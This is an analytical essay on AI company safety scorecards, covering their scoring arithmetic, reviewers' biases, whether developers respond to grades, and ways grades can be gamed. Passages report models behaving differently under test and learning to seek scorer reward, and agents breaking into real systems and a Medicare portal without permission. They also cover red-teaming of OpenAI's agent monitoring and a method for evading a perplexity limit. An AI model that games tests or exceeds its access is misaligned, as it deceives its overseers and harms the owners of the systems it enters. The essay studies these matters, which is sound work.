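The overall score is a plain average of the domain scores, so the private weights reviewers use to reach those scores can't explain this. The institute seems instead to round overall scores down to the next letter. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) with a 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI got an F with a 0.65, which is closer to a D- (0.7). If the institute also rounds domain scores down, Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment could stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's six domain letters would then fit any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

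| Company | Average of the six letters | Upper limit if letters are rounded down | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.90 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.45 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.27 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

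All nine published scores fall within these limits. They don't fit rounding to the nearest letter, which would give Meta at most 1.26 and Z.ai at most 0.82, both below their published scores. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), six of seven companies' scores pass the same test. The exception is DeepSeek, whose letters imply a score of at least 0.38, while the institute published 0.37.

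The Future of Life Institute's documents contain a few inconsistencies, which make the results harder to check but do not suggest that anyone altered them. The table in the 2026 report gives OpenAI a C, but the text above it gives a C+. A score of 2.28 is a C if rounded down and a C+ if rounded to the nearest grade. The report also states that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, although the highest grade in the table is a D+. The institute's website describes a scale with whole letters only, so most of the grades have no listed value.

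An outsider can therefore confirm that the overall scores are plausible, but can't reproduce them exactly. Outsiders can't reproduce the domain grades at all, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and nobody publishes the weights.

SaferAI's scores are much easier to check. Stelling and colleagues weight their four dimensions equally, and for all 12 companies they assessed, the overall score matches the average of the four published dimension scores. Anthropic's average is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which they report as 34 percent. They also publish the weight of each criterion, and a quotation and explanation for each of their 780 individual scores. A reader who thinks Google DeepMind deserved 50 percent on a criterion instead of 25 can change that number and recalculate the overall score.

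The drawback of this openness is that Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a commitment but can't tell whether the commitment is any good. A company can get credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. Reviewers with more discretion can take such problems into account. The institute's reviewers, for instance, thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

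Confidential grades also hide how much the reviewers disagreed. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but the order of those two companies means very little. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one of them changing a single F to a D- would move a company's overall score by 0.7 / 42, or about 0.017.

### Grading preparation for something that hasn't happened

Researchers can count some of the harm AI already causes. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's automated monitor counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and prominent cases, so it may miss many incidents involving Chinese companies.

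A researcher could test the current harms grades by counting the incidents each company had after the grades came out and dividing by its number of users. Earlier incidents wouldn't be a fair test, because reviewers had already taken some of them into account. The domain also includes safety benchmarks, user privacy and military contracts, so even a perfect count would test only part of the grade.

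No similar test exists for the existential safety grade. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose for illustration that a company with an F has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a company with an A has a 0.1 percent chance. The first company would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with about 99 percent for the second. A grader would therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe about whether an A was safer than an F.

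Defenders of the grades can answer that people can recognise poor preparation without seeing a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues point out that other industries learned safety gradually from accidents, and that AI developers may not be able to do the same because some potential harms are irreversible or global. They took their criteria from practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. If a company has no way of detecting that a model is working against it, an expert can reasonably conclude that the company isn't ready for such a model.

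This argument supports low grades better than high ones. A missing safeguard is good evidence of a problem, but a company could have every safeguard on the list and still fail because of something the experts hadn't thought of. It is also uncertain how well aviation practices carry over to AI, since an AI system, unlike an aircraft, might try to hide its faults from inspectors.

Another weakness is that graders see mostly what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and must assume official reports are truthful. A bad grade may therefore mean that a company is careless or only that it is secretive. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises businesses to use the index to compare how suppliers are governed, because a grade doesn't certify that a particular model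 is safe to use.

### The reviewers' own views

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and several of its reviewers are also very worried about advanced AI. A panel that thought these risks were remote might have given much better grades for existential safety, or left the domain out.

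The grading scale rewards some policy views. Only a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards" can get an A for information sharing. A developer that discloses everything but believes a proposed safety law would do harm doesn't meet that description.

Two of the ten indicators in this domain are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's own open letter, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on the letter would add about 0.07 to the overall score, enough to give OpenAI a C+. In practice the letter seems to have counted for little, since Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive was the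 only company leader known to have signed it.

The dispute over pausing development probably matters more. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It now makes a pause depend partly on what competitors do, and argues that stopping alone could be counterproductive because the risk depends on several developers. Reviewers treated this change as a retreat that had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. The lower grade is deserved if they are right that a promise to stop regardless of competitors is necessary, but it penalises a sensible policy if Anthropic is right. The evidence in the grading sheets can't settle who is right.

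Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. This is partly true, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release weights, and both got a C- for current harms while Mistral got an F. The institute also credited open weights for giving outside researchers full access to a model. Openness therefore explains little of Mistral's last place. The company had also published no safety framework and had done badly on safety benchmarks.

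### How far the scorecards agree

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's framework scores have five companies in common.

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The SaferAI and AI Lab Watch scorecards rank nine of the ten possible pairs among five companies in the same order. Two random rankings would match at least that well only about 4 percent of the time. The exception is the pair of Meta and Google DeepMind, where SaferAI placed Meta one percentage point higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments to modelling risks and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab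 Watch, which also considers research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

The graders share material, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. For the safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for the existential safety domain. If SaferAI had overlooked an important kind of commitment, the institute could have missed it too.

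The graders also differ on how good the leaders are. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, which their scale places close to "robust", while SaferAI gave it barely a third of the available marks. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version and the institute assessed the April 2026 version, but the later version had the weaker promise to pause, so the change is unlikely to explain the higher grade. SaferAI measures companies against what it would expect of a mature high-risk industry. A company that matched the best of the 12 developers on every criterion would still score only 51 percent.

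Rankings can also vary by domain. In the AI Safety Index, Meta is well ahead of Z.ai overall, but Z.ai has a C- for current harms and Meta has a D-. A business choosing a chatbot for children might care more about current harms than about the other five domains.

G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, received SaferAI's third-highest score, 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. A framework written with the grader's advice may well be better, but it is also likely to fit the grader's criteria. Readers can examine the published reasons for each of G42's marks, but they can't compare the marks with the AI Safety Index, which doesn't cover the company.

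## How AI developers respond to safety grades, and how the grades could be gamed

Nobody has run an experiment on AI scorecards like the one on American spam senders. Graders publish every company's results at once, so there is no comparison group of similar companies that were graded privately or not at all. The best available method is to compare one edition with the next and consider what besides the grades could have caused each change.

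The Future of Life Institute published its first Safety Index, covering six companies, in late 2024. The table gives the overall scores from the three later editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
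| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the seven companies graded in all three editions went from 1.40 to 1.64 to 1.47. Some of that movement probably came from changes in the grading, since the number of indicators grew from 33 to 35 to 37 and the panel went from six reviewers to eight to seven. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in five months and then fell most of the way back. In the Winter edition, reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulation requires, so a change in how reviewers treated that regulation is at least as plausible an explanation as a sudden improvement and collapse in DeepSeek's practices.

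Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026, but it would have come fourth even if its score hadn't changed, because Z.ai and xAI both fell below its old score of 1.10. Meta's grades improved for risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Its grade for current harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring outcomes, fell from D+ to D-. Both indicators added in 2026 are in that domain, so a change in Meta's conduct doesn't fully explain the fall. The Future of Life Institute also notes that Meta's attitude toward AI risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, which could explain the better grades even if the index had no influence.

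xAI lost 0.52 points between the last two editions. The scandal over sexual images made with Grok can't directly account for much of this, because xAI already had an F for current harms. If the institute rounds domain scores down, as its published figures suggest, the most xAI could have lost there is about 0.12 points of its overall score. The biggest falls were in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D). xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey, so reviewers may have been marking down its silence as well as its conduct.

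### Who answers the survey

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey "for the first time" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had already answered the previous edition that summer (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new. In 2026 Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

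Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the level of participation showed companies cared. Three of the seven graded companies answered in mid-2025, then five of eight, then five of nine, so participation has risen since mid-2025 but is no longer growing. A company can also answer the survey without making its models any safer.

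Tegmark is describing the effect of his own institute's product. In Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, he also says the industry is taking the index more seriously, and cites Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Neither article quotes a developer saying that a grade changed a decision. Companies might prefer not to admit this, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that the grades had no effect.

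### Did companies follow the advice?

The Future of Life Institute tells each company how to improve its grade. A company that responds to grades should do at least some of what the institute asked, so checking whether it did is a more specific test than looking at overall scores. The table tracks seven requests the institute made in July 2025.

| Company | Request in July 2025 | Position in June 2026 |
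|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Published |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Not public, but described in the survey |
| Meta | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Available only to the people it covers |
| xAI | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Not public |
| xAI | Strengthen its draft safety framework | Published a final version, which reviewers consider effectively non-binding |
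| Zhipu AI | Publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul | None |
| DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework | None |

Of the four companies, only Anthropic published the whistleblowing policy the institute had asked for, and it had other reasons to do so. It had already made a voluntary commitment on whistleblowing in its safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A separate campaign, described in *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), was also asking for publication. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites the index in support of that request, and AIWI helped with the institute's research on these policies, so the campaign and the index were not independent pressures. A scandal, rather than a grade, had earlier led OpenAI to publish its policy, after journalists revealed that its departure agreements stopped people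 from criticising the company.

The law was also changing. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Meta told the institute that it was writing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. The same words appear in the institute's summary of SB 53, which suggests that Meta's lawyers were working from the statute.

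OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is a better candidate for an effect of the index. In the Winter 2025 survey, OpenAI said the policy set no timelines for acknowledging or resolving a report (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI updated the policy in January 2026, and the institute then gave it full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. OpenAI may have added these deadlines because it noticed the gap when answering the survey. But the monthly updates required by SB 53 would have given it a reason to set deadlines anyway.

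Safety frameworks even more clearly originated outside the grades. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first of them to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the first Safety Index, sixteen companies promised to publish one. The institute links the newer and fuller versions to approaching deadlines under American and European law. The EU's code of practice also lists publishing a whistleblower policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture, so a company could follow the code and raise its grade with the same document.

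### Promises that companies weakened

By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They also thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause in earlier versions of its framework.

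This promise was a good test of whether a public grade can hold a company to its commitments, because the institute cares a great deal about it. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that criticised the company for weakening the promise. Its new framework was more detailed and provided for outside reviews, which apparently counted for more than the weaker promise. Meta's framework grade rose as well. A company watching these results would learn that it can soften a commitment and still get a better grade if it improves the rest of the document.

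Praise did not keep good practices in place either. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risks, and for not training its models on users' data. By December it reported that Anthropic's latest risk assessment had no such trial, and that the company had begun training on users' conversations by default. In 2026 no graded company had run such a trial on its flagship model.

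Competition is the most likely explanation for the weaker pause commitments, since several now depend explicitly on what rivals do. Tegmark similarly says that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to release products before their competitors. The index may still have slowed the retreat, but nobody can observe how these companies would have behaved without it.

### Three years of transparency scores

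Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index offers stronger evidence that grading can change what companies do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers were asked to submit their own reports for the 2024 edition and could use them to disclose information that had not been public before. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models, and some set up internal processes for preparing the reports.

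The average score rose by 21 points that year, and since the 100 indicators hadn't changed, new disclosures explain much of the rise. This is real but limited evidence that companies respond to being graded. A transparency grader wants companies to disclose information, so a disclosure that raises the score also achieves the grader's immediate aim. A safety grader can't assume that whatever raises a company's score also improves safety.

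The fall of about 17 points in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Judging by the published group averages, those three companies account for about 5 of the 17 points. Companies that left the index could account for some of the rest. The researchers also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, and Anthropic, whose score fell by 5.

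Some of the decline came from changes in companies' behaviour. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The rankings also suggest that behaviour changed, because criteria that became equally harder for every company would have left their order the same. Of the six companies graded in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. The new indicators may have suited some companies better than others, but their effect would have had to be very uneven to cause that reversal without any change in behaviour.

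IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand such information before they sign a contract. Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. In the American spam experiment, publicity also seemed to work mainly on the worst performers.

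Grades can also change companies' behaviour by influencing legislators. According to Wan and colleagues, the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose AI models drew on the 2023 index. If so, the index deserves some credit even for improvements in disclosure that the law prompted. But the researchers are describing the influence of their own work, and lawmakers had many other sources.

### Good policies and bad records

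It matters whether anyone has observed a way of gaming grades or only suggested that it could work. Reviewers have observed companies with respectable policies and poor records. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba treated whistleblowers in ways that were inconsistent with the companies' written rules. Some of the evidence is complaints and allegations that the companies may dispute. It also doesn't show that anyone wrote a policy to get a better grade, so checkbox compliance describes this pattern better than gaming does.

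The institute's analysis of whistleblowing policies shows how such a gap can arise. The institute scores each policy out of 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta average about 8 for provisions specific to AI, such as protecting someone who reports a breach of the safety framework, but only 0.5 for running the system well. No company gets any marks for measuring whether its system works, or for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends. A lawyer can add a clause about AI in an afternoon, while tracking retaliation takes staff and years. But the institute gives 0 when it has no information, so some companies may be doing this work without disclosing it.

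Some companies have also been mildly selective in their survey answers. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions in the last two surveys and still counted as having responded. In 2025 Google chose the option for companies with a public whistleblowing policy and linked to its code of conduct, adding that other policies were internal. The institute later concluded that Google DeepMind had no public policy. Google's explanation would have kept anyone who read the full answer from being misled, but a table showing only the option each company chose would have misled readers.

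The institute accepts companies' reports without verifying them, so a developer could raise its grade by giving a false survey answer, but nobody has shown that any developer has done so.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can also game the tests themselves, as researchers have observed on Chatbot Arena, a capability leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

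Picking the best-scoring version raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. If chance causes scores to vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. The Safety Index uses this leaderboard only to decide which companies to include, so this method would not raise a company's safety grade.

Something similar could happen with safety tests. Four of the nine current harms indicators are public benchmarks, and a developer could train a model on similar questions or publish only the results of its best-scoring version. So far this is only a possibility for the Safety Index. One sign of it would be a model that did well on the published questions but badly on new ones of the same kind. Stanford HAI reported weaker results under jailbreaks, but that isn't evidence of gaming, because a deliberate attack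 is a harder test.

A safety benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if nobody games it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general ability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. One of the institute's reviewers similarly complained that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences in the largest risks are marginal.

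### Models that recognise a test

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that models can alter their behaviour according to context, which makes safety testing harder. Restaurant owners who expect an inspector have to decide to clean the kitchen, but an AI model might behave better in a test without anyone at the company intending it.

Training may encourage this. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic scorer rewards good answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the scorer would reward one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had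 been taught the scorer would reward.

Researchers have observed models learning to please a scorer, but under artificial conditions. The experiment used one training run, and a model in ordinary use is rarely told so plainly that its scorer and its users disagree. It is possible but not established that this behavior has raised any company's published grade. If a model has learned to look for what a test rewards, though, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave when nobody is testing it, and an honest developer would be misled along with the grader.

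### Why reporting incidents can look bad

A grader who counts incidents can only count the ones that become known. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and reports 8, while another has 40 and reports 4. The first appears twice as dangerous, although the second had four times as many incidents. The first developer could improve its apparent record by looking less carefully for incidents.

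AI developers disclosed several safety incidents after the Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were meant to be simulations. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

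The next edition's reviewers will have to decide whether OpenAI's 19 cases show that its agents behave unusually badly or that OpenAI looks harder and publishes more. If another developer has published none, reviewers can't tell whether it had no incidents, failed to notice them or didn't disclose them.

Reviewers have been inconsistent about rewarding disclosure. They gave Alibaba credit for dealing properly with an incident in which its AI acted without permission, and praised it for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. But some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation, though a company with no reporting channel is likely to have few such reports.

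Grades can also fail to account for late disclosure. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. A grader that gives full credit for any disclosure would score a report made three months later the same as one made that day.

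### Inspectors inside the company

An inspector with access to a company can check things that a grader has to take on trust. In July 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR reviewed that claim in October 2026, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of the company's safeguards. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

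METR had also seen examples that don't appear in the public version of its review, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Safety Index has an indicator for internal monitoring, which it assesses mainly from public documents. A grader working from the public evidence would have been too generous to Anthropic, the company with the highest grade.

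Inspection can also find a specific fault that engineers can fix, which gives them more to work with than a letter grade does. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. When they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, though it may have already planned to do so.

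The drawback of inspection is that it requires the developer's permission. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, and can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The least careful developers have the least reason to sign such agreements, and a company can end one that becomes embarrassing.

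The Safety Index's reviewers thought that payments from developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, limited the independence of earlier outside tests. In 2026 the institute began asking companies about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator. A law could remove the need for permission, and the institute notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

### A limit that developers could get around

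Developers have more reason to game a measurement when it is used to set a limit on them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

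To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every correct word 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's performance on a task without making it better at predicting text.

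A developer could game a perplexity limit without making its model less capable. Suppose the model has a perplexity of 8 and the minimum allowed is 10. The developer cuts every probability to 80 percent of its old value and spreads the remaining 20 percent thinly over the whole vocabulary. Perplexity rises to about 8 / 0.8 = 10, which meets the limit, but the model's first choice for each word stays the same. Nobody has reported a developer doing this. A grader who received only the perplexity figure couldn't detect the change, though an inspector who examined the model probably could.

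### What better scorecards would cost

The evidence supports several changes to AI scorecards, and each has a price.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score the previous year's evidence under the new criteria as well | Changes in criteria look like changes in conduct | Much more work for the graders |
| Grade detection and prompt reporting separately from the number of incidents | Silent companies look safer | Companies may report many trivial incidents for credit |
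| Compare each promise with what the company did | Policies can be good while records are poor | Evidence often depends on leaks and lawsuits |
| Keep some test questions secret and replace them often | Developers can tune models to known tests | Companies can't check or challenge their results |
| Include findings from inspectors | Public evidence can be too flattering | It favours companies that let inspectors in |

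The first change would add a lot of work for the Transparency Index team, which already took a year to produce the 2025 edition. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a model for the third. It scored companies on whether their publicly disclosed behaviour matched what they had promised the US government, so a company that keeps a promise without disclosing it gets no credit.

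Graders could also test whether publication makes a difference. There are too few leading developers to divide into groups, but the Safety Index has 37 indicators for each of nine companies, or 333 results. The institute could give each company all its results privately and publish only a random half in the first year. If companies improved more on the published half, publicity would be the likely reason. This would be better evidence than anything available now, although readers would have to wait a year for the other results, and some improvements would affect several indicators at once, making the effect of publication harder to measure.

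### Should there be an overall letter?

Anthropic's grade changed in all six domains between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but its overall grade stayed at C+, with scores of 2.67 and 2.66. A reader who saw only the overall grade would miss those changes.

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
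| Governance | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ |

The overall letter grade can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C, which the institute marked with a downward arrow, but its score had dropped by only 0.03, from just above the cut-off to just below it.

Averaging the domains can also affect where companies put their effort. Publishing a policy and answering a survey take far less work than figuring out how to control a system more capable than people. As long as all of these count toward the same average, a company that cares only about its overall grade will start with the policy and the survey.

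Zach Stein-Perlman, who graded developers for AI Lab Watch, also had doubts about the scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

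The institute would get somewhat less attention if it dropped the overall letter. Journalists can put "C+" in a headline, and far fewer people will read a table of 54 grades. If developers respond to grades out of concern for their reputation, they might respond less to a result that is harder to quote. Journalists would probably also calculate their own average.

There is little evidence that the overall letter grade has changed any developer's behavior, and good evidence that it hides important changes. The institute could publish the six domain grades without averaging them and list the lowest first. For the three leading companies, that would be existential safety, a grade they can't raise just by answering a survey.
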